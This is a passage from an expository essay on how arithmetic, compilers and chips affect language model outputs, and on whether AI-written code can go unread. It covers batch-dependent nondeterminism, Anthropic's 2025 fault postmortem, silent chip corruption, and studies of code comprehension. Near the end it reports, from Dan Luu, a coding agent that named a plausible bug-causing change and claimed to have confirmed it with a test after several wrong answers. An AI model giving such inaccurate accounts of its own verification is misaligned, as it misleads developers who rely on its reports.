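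A better trial would teach a randomly chosen half of a group of working programmers about a topic such as caches, while the other half spent the same number of hours on their programming language. Months later, the researchers would compare the speed and correctness of the code both halves had written in their ordinary work. The researchers should not tell the programmers to look for slow loops. Kieras and Bovair warned people that the device would sometimes fail, and people could see that it had failed when a light didn't flash. Programmers with a slow loop get no such signal, so an experiment that points out the problem can't test whether knowing about the machine helps them notice it, which might be where that knowledge matters most.

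## How arithmetic, compilers and chips change what a language model writes

A slow loop still produces the right table, but with a language model, the layers below can change the output itself.

An operator can set a number called the temperature to 0 so that the program always takes the most likely token, but its answers to the same prompt still vary.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and the timing of a chip's cores is mostly not the reason, as Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Many engineers believe it is, because a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of additions at once and floating-point totals depend on the order of the additions. They think that order depends on which core happens to finish first.

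### Why a busy server gives a different answer

In one test, the lab multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. The cores may well have finished in a different order each time, but the order affects the total only if each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as that part is ready. Some training code does this, but the computation that turns a prompt into the next token normally doesn't. Usually one core computes a whole sum alone, and when several cores share a sum, the software combines their parts in a fixed order.

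A server that received exactly the same requests at the same moments would therefore give the same answers. But no user controls what other people send, and that changes the arithmetic:

1. To keep the chip busy, the server processes many people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment.
2. With a large batch, there are enough sums for every core to do whole ones.
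3. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and then adds up the parts.
4. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. One core working from left to right gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same thing happens twice more, so the total is 1.00. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 1.00 and the second gets 0.008. Their sum is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Each method gives the same total every time, but the server switches between them as the number of people using it changes.

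Other users affect the sum only through the amount of work they add, not through their words. The lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example used large numbers that nearly cancel, which makes rounding errors far bigger than usual.

### One prompt and 80 answers

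To see how this affects text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72 versions.

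Both birthplaces are correct, and the model had probably given the two continuations almost the same score, so a change in the last digits was enough to reverse their order. Such a change wouldn't have altered the choice where one token scored far above the others, which is why long stretches came out the same.

The lab then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. This is strong evidence that those routines had caused the differences, although the test used only one prompt and one model.

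Other tests had similar results. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time, then again on a server receiving about six requests a second. In the answers they plotted, the two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. A second difference usually followed almost immediately, because the model chooses each token based on those before it.

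*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical results once the testers fixed the chip type, software versions, number format and number of chips sharing the model. Batch size stopped affecting the results of the first stage, reading the prompt, when prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, because a prompt that long keeps the cores busy at any batch size. Some results did vary from run to run, and the testers traced them to particular routines for unpacking compressed weights. The common explanation is therefore right in some cases, but such routines have become rare.

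*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that splitting a model across a different number of chips changes the order of addition, which can change the answer at temperature 0 even if the batch size is fixed.

### The price of repeatable answers

The remedy is to split each sum the same way regardless of batch size. This is hardest for attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens. A long text has too many earlier tokens for one core to handle quickly, so the usual software divides them into however many equal pieces will keep the chip busy. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the pieces, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

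This keeps the chip from working in the fastest way. In the lab's test, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the lab's first repeatable version, and 42 after the lab improved the attention routine. The lab hadn't tried very hard to make the new routines fast.

Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when only some users want repeatable answers. A server handling 11 ordinary requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Gond and colleagues instead generate tokens with the faster routines, check them afterwards in groups of a fixed size, and redo any that differ. More than half of the requests needed nothing redone.

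Two widely used programs for running language models soon added repeatable modes. SGLang's developers described theirs within weeks, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but the mode is off by default. vLLM's similar option, described in *Batch Invariance*, was still in beta in November 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek used repeatable routines for both training and serving its latest model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports almost no overhead, though this is the company's own assessment. *Detent* (2026) assumes such routines are available and keeps the batch from affecting which one the software chooses, at nearly normal speed according to its full title.

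Rounding can also affect a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write answers, and another uses the grades for those answers to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the second calculates slightly different probabilities from those used to write the answers. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems without correcting for this, the model's score collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched bit for bit, and also when a statistical correction was used instead. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how vLLM's developers later ran this kind of training with an exact match.

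### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

Every total is a valid result of floating-point arithmetic, so these differences do not mean that anything is broken. But the same layers can also go wrong, and then a user sees worse answers without knowing why.

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its release. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging file of weights. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", Clinton wrote, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024). By the summer of 2025, Claude was running on three makes of chip, and its answers did get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, all outside the weights:

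- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic shared out the work, it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious errors in it.
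- In late August, new code for choosing tokens triggered a fault in a compiler. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The compiler was XLA, which translates programs for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Claude's software normally draws the next token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99 or 0.999. To find them, it has to sort probabilities that are spread over dozens of chips.

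In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mixed numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU's processing units are built for 32, so by default the compiler, XLA, may run some steps in 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could then disagree.

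Suppose one step calculates the highest token probability in 32 bits as 0.5012, while another step has the same token's probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available number is 0.5. A program that keeps only tokens that reach the highest probability would then discard the most likely token. XLA's settings allowed this difference in precision, much as GCC's settings allow it to fuse a multiplication with an addition.

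In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Nobody knew that the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, a real compiler bug.

The code used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly. Such a search should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they do little harm. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this one returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The fault could also come or go depending on which operations ran before and after the search, or whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Comparing two compiled versions, the method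 that exposed hundreds of C compiler bugs, would have caught the fault only if the test used a batch size that triggered it.

Anthropic switched to an exact search, which turned out to have a smaller performance penalty than it used to, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit arithmetic.

### Why it took weeks to find

Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users were reporting. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), this was partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A wrong token in the middle of reasoning may not change the final answer, so a test that grades only the final answer can miss it.

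Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy tests, and noise could easily hide the first fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests and ruined every answer it touched, the score would fall by less than one percentage point. Choosing a different 1,000 questions of the same difficulty would typically change the score by about 1.3 points.

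Users were better placed to notice the faults, but their reports didn't suggest a single cause. Each fault had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in how the servers shared work.

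On 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for reporting details that had eventually helped it isolate the bugs, though it listed only two at that point. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, and it now runs quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody outside the company can check it against the servers' records.

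### Chips that get the answer wrong

The XLA error came from the compiler, but a chip can also carry out correct instructions incorrectly. A small manufacturing defect or wear may make one circuit fail for certain inputs, perhaps only at certain temperatures. The chip reports no error, so engineers call this silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta described a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1<sup>52</sup> right. A program was using results like these as file sizes, so some files went missing.

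Google reported in the same year that it found a few such cores in every several thousand machines. Alibaba's cloud business and its academic partners tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that 3.61 per 10,000 were faulty. By 2025, Meta's engineers were estimating about one fault per thousand devices.

At that last rate, about 16 of the 16,384 GPUs Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model would sometimes give wrong results. Over 54 days, the training job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed six of those stops to silent corruption. That is one every nine days, which fits Google's estimate that such errors would affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Both figures leave out errors that nobody caught.

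In 2025, researchers at Harvard and Amazon studied how the errors affect a model by comparing training on machines that had failed hardware checks with the same training on healthy ones. Most of the errors were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and on some machines the measure of how badly a model predicts text suddenly jumped. So a faulty chip can produce a model that looks normal but differs from the one a healthy chip would have produced. These figures all cover devices and training, so they don't show how often a faulty chip spoils an answer to a user.

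Repeatable arithmetic makes faulty chips much easier to find. Engineers can run the same step on two machines, and if the results differ at all, one of the machines is faulty. Without repeatable arithmetic, they can't tell a small hardware error from ordinary differences in rounding. Google used this kind of replay when it trained Gemini, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists finding hardware problems among the benefits of deterministic training.

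### Which differences come from the model

A person testing a language model usually sees only that two answers differ. The pattern of the differences gives some idea of the cause:

| What the tester sees | Most likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary at a normal temperature | The random draw | Use a repeatable mode and fix the random seed |
| Answers at temperature 0 match for a while, then split | Batch size, at a point where two tokens were nearly tied | Compare the two tokens' probabilities |
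| Answers change after a move to other chips or software | Rounding, or a fault in the new setup | Compare scores over many questions |
| Stray characters or broken code from one service only | A fault in that service | Send the same prompts to another company that runs the model |
| One machine disagrees with the rest in a repeatable mode | A faulty chip | Repeat the calculation elsewhere |

The variation in the top row is evidence about the model. If the model agrees to a dangerous request in 3% of random draws, some users will get that answer. A tester using temperature 0 might see a refusal every time and miss the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues against deterministic inference altogether, but with SGLang or vLLM, testers can give each draw its own seed, collect hundreds of different answers and still reproduce any one of them.

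When the same prompt gets different outputs at temperature 0, the difference is also partly evidence about the model. The load on the server determined whether the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens" or "New York City", but only because the model had scored the two almost equally. If a refusal turns into an agreement when the server is busy, the tester has found a prompt to which the model could easily respond either way, which a single run would not have shown.

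When testers compare two versions of a model, a gain may be luck if it is smaller than the difference between identical tests of the same version, as with repeated training runs. Testers should therefore run the old version more than once and, where they can, run both versions on the same chips and software.

When a service seems to get worse, the cause may be above the model as well as below it. In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude's answers had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced this to three changes in its products: a different default for how much effort the model put into reasoning, a fault that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Developers who sent prompts directly through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected, so comparing their answers with those from the products would have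 shown that the model was fine. The same comparison would have misled users in August 2025, because the faults then also affected the programming interface. Comparing Anthropic's service with Amazon's and Google's clouds would have worked better, since two of the three faults never affected those clouds and the third hardly did.

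## Whether AI-written code can go unread like compiled code

A coding agent uses a language model to write code from instructions in ordinary language, then runs the code and changes it until it seems to work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its agent, Claude Code, had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's own codebase as of May 2026. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and some programmers think they will soon have as little reason to read an agent's code.

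In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Anil Dash (2026) recalls older programmers who at first checked the assembly code their tools produced, but stopped as they learned to trust the tools. Dash thinks the same may be happening with coding agents, and that writing elegant Python could become like writing very fast assembly, a skill that people pay for only in special cases.

In Dash's model, people do more than trust the agent. They write specifications, give it enough context, pay for spare versions in case some fail, and run tests, including human tests for which a named person is accountable.

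Brian Kung (2026), in *on ai assisted coding*, notes that only compiler engineers still worry about what compilers produce, and expects worry about language models to fade in the same way. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, also compares resistance to agents with the mistrust of earlier layers. Fortran's sceptics changed their minds quickly, but programmers stopped checking compiled code because they rarely found mistakes in it. We can't tell from the history of compilers whether mistakes will become as rare in code written by agents.

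### Why people stopped writing assembly

*Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, a post on LessWrong, disputes a claim often made in this comparison, that people gave up assembly because compilers got better at it than almost any human. Its example is a program that puts 5 million numbers into a hash table with room for 10 million, then looks them up one at a time and adds them. A hash table scatters its entries across memory, so the compiled code jumps around to find each number. The programmer knows that the program needs every number and that the empty places hold zero, so hand-written assembly can go straight through the memory and add everything it finds. This ran about 14 times faster. The compiler couldn't make the change itself, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the total.

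Even so, the post's author would almost never write such assembly. A programmer who edits the compiler's output has to redo the edit after each compilation, and mixing hand-written assembly with C means keeping track of two models of the machine. One reader replied that most programs spend their time waiting for a database or a network, so the extra speed would go unnoticed. Another pointed out that going through the memory in order takes only a small change to the C code.

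If this is right, people will stop writing code by hand once an agent's code is seldom worth improving, even if some people could still write better code. Someone who corrects an agent's code may also find that the agent repeats the bad pattern next time, much as recompiling a program overwrites a patch made to the compiled code.

The argument explains why people tolerate slow code, but not why they would tolerate wrong answers. Programmers could ignore the missed 14-fold gain because the compiled program still printed the right sum. A team also normally keeps its C code and throws the machine code away, whereas a team that uses an agent normally keeps the agent's code and throws away the conversation that produced it. That code is then the only full description of what the program does, so anyone who wants to know has to read it or ask an agent to.

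### Repeatability, ambiguity and the missing contract

In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler writes that "LLMs are not compilers". Her main objection to the comparison is that a compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output, and a language model doesn't. She asks developers to imagine that they are on call and will be woken at night by any failure, and to decide when they would release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines that they hadn't read.

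Operators can now make a language model's output repeatable, though doing so slows it down. A team could then rebuild the same program from the same instructions, but if the program didn't do what the team meant, every rebuild would have the same mistake. Compilers also change their output from one version to the next, but few people mind because both versions follow the rules of the language.

Repeatability still has practical value. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a team's agent starts to behave differently after an AI company updates its model, even though the team has changed nothing. Vivek Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* replies to objections like Böckeler's by arguing that all engineering combines unreliable components. That is true, but engineers need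 a way to detect when a component has failed, as TCP detects lost packets.

Ambiguity is harder to remove than randomness. Alperen Keles thinks it also matters more, because many different programs can satisfy the same request and the model has to choose between them (*LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*). Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate payments from its records. The program might delete any second payment of the same amount by the same customer on the same day, or only repeat payments with the same reference number. Both fit the request, but the first would delete a valid payment if a customer bought the same coffee twice in one day.

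Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language in a short 1978 essay, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought formal languages helped programmers, though many people saw them as a burden that machines should remove. He argued that a formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He therefore expected machines that accepted ordinary language to make more work for their users. He pointed to Greek mathematics, which he thought had got stuck because it relied on words and pictures instead of symbols. Machines now accept ordinary language, but that doesn't answer his objection, which was about whether people can say precisely what they mean in it.

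Customers have always given programmers vague instructions, though. The programmer who decided what "duplicate" meant usually knew there was a decision to make, but when an agent decides, perhaps nobody knows there was one.

Even a clear request doesn't guarantee a correct program, because no contract defines which outputs an agent may produce. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits asked leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. The obvious translation, `return n + 1`, behaves differently when a C `int` would overflow, and none of the models pointed this out. A good programmer might miss it too, but the difference can be found in the definitions of the two languages, while no such document exists for a request to build a shop's website.

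A contract also helps people repair the tool. Csmith showed that compilers have bugs too, and Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, doesn't think bugs are the important difference between compilers and LLMs. When somebody reports a bug in GCC or Clang, its developers can find the faulty lines, correct them, and add a test to catch the bug if it returns. Nobody can do this for an agent that misread a request, because nobody can find the weights responsible or change only those. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* adds that obviously wrong code fails at once, but "plausible code survives long enough to become your problem".

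The missing contract is the main reason somebody has to check AI-written code. The agent may write a different version of a program each time, but that wouldn't matter if every version were guaranteed to meet its contract. Without that guarantee, somebody has to check the program even if the agent writes it identically every time. Ambiguity matters because people can't write the contract until they have decided what they want.

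### A language model inside a compiler

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, tried to supply the contract. In their language, Djinnlang, a programmer writes only a specification, a language model writes the code along with a proof that it is correct, and a conventional program checks the proof. This Djinnlang function, adapted from an example in the paper, finds the largest number in a list:

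```
func largest(numbers: seq<int>) -> top: int
requires |numbers| >= 1:
    top in numbers
    for n in numbers:
        n <= top
```

The specification requires the list to contain at least one number, the result `top` to be in the list, and no number in the list to be larger than `top`. It doesn't include a method for finding `top`. For the list 3, 7, 1, the only possible result is 7.

Ordinary specifications often allow several answers. If the programmer left out the line `top in numbers`, then 8 and 9 would also be acceptable results for this list. Djinnlang rejects such a specification. The model has to prove that any two acceptable results are equal:

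for all inputs x and results o<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub>: if x is valid and both (x, o<sub>1</sub>) and (x, o<sub>2</sub>) meet the specification, then o<sub>1</sub> = o<sub>2</sub>

The model also has to prove that every valid input has an acceptable result, which catches specifications that contradict themselves. Then it writes the code and proves that the code always gives the specified result. A translator first copies the specification into Dafny, an existing language with an automatic proof checker. If Dafny rejects a proof, the model reads the error message and tries again. The system also searches the model's work for commands that make Dafny accept something without proof.

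Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra. Both models completed all 256 of the required pieces of code and proof. The table compares their first versions, before either model tried to make its programs faster:

| Program and test | Lines of specification | Lines of code, Claude | Lines of code, GPT | Running time, Claude | Running time, GPT |
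|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver, hard puzzles | 70 | 303 | 76 | 0.65 s | over 900 s |
| Text compressor, 4 MB of text | 81 | 448 | 72 | 0.91 s | crashed |
| Interpreter for a small language, a billion steps | 166 | 257 | 187 | 76.9 s | 211.7 s |

The two models wrote very different code from the same specification, and no one had to read either version to establish that its results were right. This is good evidence that a contract can make up for a lack of repeatability.

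The compressor that crashed had also passed the proof checker. It ran out of stack, the memory used to track unfinished function calls, and the proof doesn't cover memory use or speed. Even after each model had tried to speed up its programs, GPT's Sudoku solver took 47.8 seconds on the hard puzzles, compared with 0.13 seconds for Claude's. The proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks like those in Spectre. Djinnlang can't yet describe programs with several threads sharing memory. Its users also have to trust the translator and Dafny.

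People still have to get the specification right. One example in the paper specifies that converting text to a number gives the integer that prints as that text, or 0 if there isn't one. This is unambiguous, but it turns " 12" into 0 because of the space, and a shop that used it to read quantities could ship nothing. Henniger and colleagues point out that the rule is very strict and show how to allow spaces. The checker can't detect this kind of mistake, because the code does what the specification says. It does catch contradictions, and it found four bugs in a draft specification of Djinnlang's own compiler.

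The specifications weren't always shorter than the code. GPT's compressor had 72 lines and its specification had 81. The compiler took 4,088 lines to specify and 4,715 to implement, not counting nearly 32,000 lines of proof. Someone who reads the specification instead of the code may have about as much to read, though the specification may be closer to how people think about the problem. A language model had also written the three test specifications, and the researchers checked them carefully.

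Claude took 21 hours to translate and speed up the three programs, which would have cost about $1,026 at list prices. GPT took 33 minutes and would have cost about $47. Djinnlang requires new proofs for each program, whereas CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct once for all programs. The programmer also has to settle details that most people would leave open, such as the exact wording of error messages. Henniger and colleagues recommend the method for software that people write once and rely on for a long time.

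Some ways to restrict a model are less demanding. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies of language models in compilers. In some, the model only chooses among optimisations the compiler already offers, so a bad choice can make the code slower but not wrong. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) proposes writing the authoritative description of a system in small formal languages, each for one subject, instead of ordinary prose.

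Most teams rely on tests instead. According to *Recent Changes* (2026) on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, tests may no longer protect against errors when agents write both the code and the tests. If an agent's code uses the wrong definition of "duplicate", its test will probably use the same definition, and the code will pass.

### Finding faults in one's own code

If people still have to read agents' code, they need to understand it well enough to notice when it is wrong. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether programmers understand code less well when a language model helped to write it. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java.

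Each participant read descriptions of three small tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They programmed one task alone, programmed another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and announced the condition only after the participant had read the description. They accepted a program only if it passed a set of tests.

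The researchers then planted faults in the programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or increasing a number by one. Participants hadn't known about this step beforehand. They looked for four faults in each of their two programs and five in an unfamiliar solution to the third task, without running the code.

| | Written alone | Written with the chatbot | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
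| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People were therefore about 20% faster on code they had written alone and found about 11% more faults in it. With four faults to find, that averages one extra fault for every three people. The researchers tested only time per fault, which combines the two differences, for statistical significance, after adjusting for the task, the order and the participant's experience. It was 22% lower for code people had written alone, with a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 1% to 38%. The gap between chatbot-assisted and unfamiliar code was much larger and much more certain.

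The test may have measured memory as much as understanding. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code.

Participants also saved far more time with the chatbot than they lost. Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, while looking for faults afterwards took 30 seconds longer with the chatbot's code. But people search their code for faults only once in an experiment like this, whereas a team may have to work on the same code for years. Participants also missed more faults in the chatbot's code, and dealing with a missed fault later can take much longer than 30 seconds.

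Participants did worse when more of their program came straight from the chatbot and when they had pasted more of the task description into it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who were struggling may have relied on the chatbot more. One participant recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self". Screen recordings showed no obvious sign that people tested the chatbot's code more thoroughly than their own.

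Each task was to write a single method, and the chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a modest model, with its reasoning switched off. Unlike current agents, it couldn't edit or run the code. A stronger model might give people less reason to look at the code, which would probably reduce their understanding, or it might write code that is easier to follow because it's closer to what they expect.

### Other experiments on understanding

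Oertel and colleagues also summarise four other experiments, all reported in 2026. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had help from AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let it write the code. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for.

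Two smaller experiments found little difference in understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues compared 21 people working with and without AI and found no major gap, although those who let the AI lead did well only while they had it. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, 15 people did better work on an existing program with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot but understood the program no better. Those who checked the assistant's work often understood the program more. Experiments this small could easily miss a difference like the one Oertel and colleagues found, so they don't contradict the others.

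People seem to learn less about code when they have AI write more of it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who let the AI write the code tended to score lower, as did people in Balepur's who used an agent instead of a chatbot. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether their software later got worse.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% said an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Most experienced developers have presumably also accepted buggy code from a colleague, and these percentages don't show how often developers accept it from either source. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. How well developers understood the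 code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority.

### Cognitive debt and its remedies

Programmers have begun to call this problem cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well their work requires them to understand it. By this definition, a developer who doesn't understand part of a system adds nothing to the debt if a colleague understands it. Code that nobody understands also adds nothing, as long as nobody will ever need to understand it.

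Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mostly by practitioners. The writers said that debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. People notice it when they have to change or explain the code, and maintenance and debugging become harder. Because the researchers searched for accounts of such debt, the review can't show how common it is.

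*write code* (2026), a post on the blog softwaredoug, describes one such case. Before coffee one morning, the writer mentioned storing some data in the user's browser, though the rest of the program used a database. The agent treated this as a decision to preserve and added so much code around it that the program probably tripled in length. The writer noticed only on reading the code, then deleted much of it by hand and found a better design while doing so.

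The practitioners in the review suggest several remedies:

- making each change small enough for a person to review
- writing down the reasons for a design
- having developers show that they understand a change before the team accepts it
- holding regular meetings to share knowledge
- watching measures of reliability for signs of trouble

The review didn't test whether these remedies work, though they sound sensible. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy, a diagram of the project's parts that updates as the agent works. Eight developers used the diagram with a chat, and eight used only the chat. The two groups scored similarly overall on understanding the project, but those with the diagram showed a better understanding of how the parts fitted together. They also trusted the agent less, which may be an advantage.

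*Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) lists the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development. The first is that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck. Another is that companies face an "apprenticeship crisis". If beginners learn to judge code partly by writing it, a company that gives the writing to agents may later have too few people who can check what the agents write.

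Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, is less worried. He accepts Naur's view that a programmer's main product is an understanding of the program, and he admits that his own understanding is less detailed when agents write the code. But he rejects about 80% of their work at a glance because it doesn't fit his picture of the system, and ends up using only about 10%. This requires him to understand the system, but not to know every line. He developed that judgement partly by writing code himself, so his experience is weak evidence about people who never have.

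### When the agent explains and repairs its own code

An agent that wrote a program can explain it and often fix it. Goedecke sometimes races agents to find the cause of a bug, and sometimes they win. In the logs, the agents propose an explanation, test it and try another. He finds that they do this well for ordinary web applications. A developer who can get a good explanation whenever one is needed has less reason to keep one in mind all the time.

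Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed would go further and keep only the specifications, tests and supporting systems needed to rebuild the software when they want it, an approach Lyu and colleagues call "regenerative software". Naur's advice to rewrite a program after its programmers had left took a lot of work to follow in 1985. If agents make rewriting easy, losing the people who understood the old code does less damage, provided the specification records what they knew about the code's purpose.

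But an agent's explanation may also be wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking an agent in 2025 to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. The agent first named a change made too late to have caused the bug. It then suggested one or two others that were obviously wrong, followed by a plausible one that it said it had confirmed with a test. Luu needed prior knowledge of the program's history to reject the early answers. Current agents make fewer such mistakes, but people therefore get less practice at catching them.

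Another difficulty, according to Goedecke, is that agents can't retain what they learn about a program. Each time an agent starts, it has to work out the program again from the code and any documentation. If nobody wrote down the reason for an odd decision, the agent can only guess.

Böckeler suggests basing how closely to read the code on how likely an error is, how much damage it could do, and how likely someone is to notice it. Better agents mainly make errors less likely, and easier to fix once they are noticed. They can take over most of the work of understanding how the code works, but they can't decide for the shop which payments count as duplicates. Someone at the shop has to know that customers sometimes buy two coffees in a day and check that both purchases are still in the records, though this doesn't require anyone there to read the code that compares payments.

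## Whether the mechanism tells you what a system can do

A software team that lets an agent write its code has to decide which jobs to give it. The team can test the agent, or it can reason from how the agent works, for example by arguing that a program that only predicts words must be unable to do certain jobs. People made this kind of argument about computers before anyone had built one.

Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she didn't think this limited it to simple output, and suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use.

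In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. For example, he might wrongly assume that two voltages in a circuit were equal. He thought that people who expect no surprises falsely assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

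One simple procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it's even or triples it and adds 1 if it's odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. The rules fit in one sentence, but hardly anyone could guess these results without doing the arithmetic.

Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. They may be right, since a machine can surprise people without originating anything. But the surprise does show that people can know a machine's rules and still be wrong about its results. He also discussed learning machines, whose teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's remark fits those machines less well, because nobody writes down the orders they end up following.

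### "It only predicts the next word"

The modern form of the argument usually goes like this:

1. A language model produces text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token.
2. So it uses only statistics about which words tend to follow which.
3. Nothing that uses only such statistics can reason.
4. So a language model can't reason.

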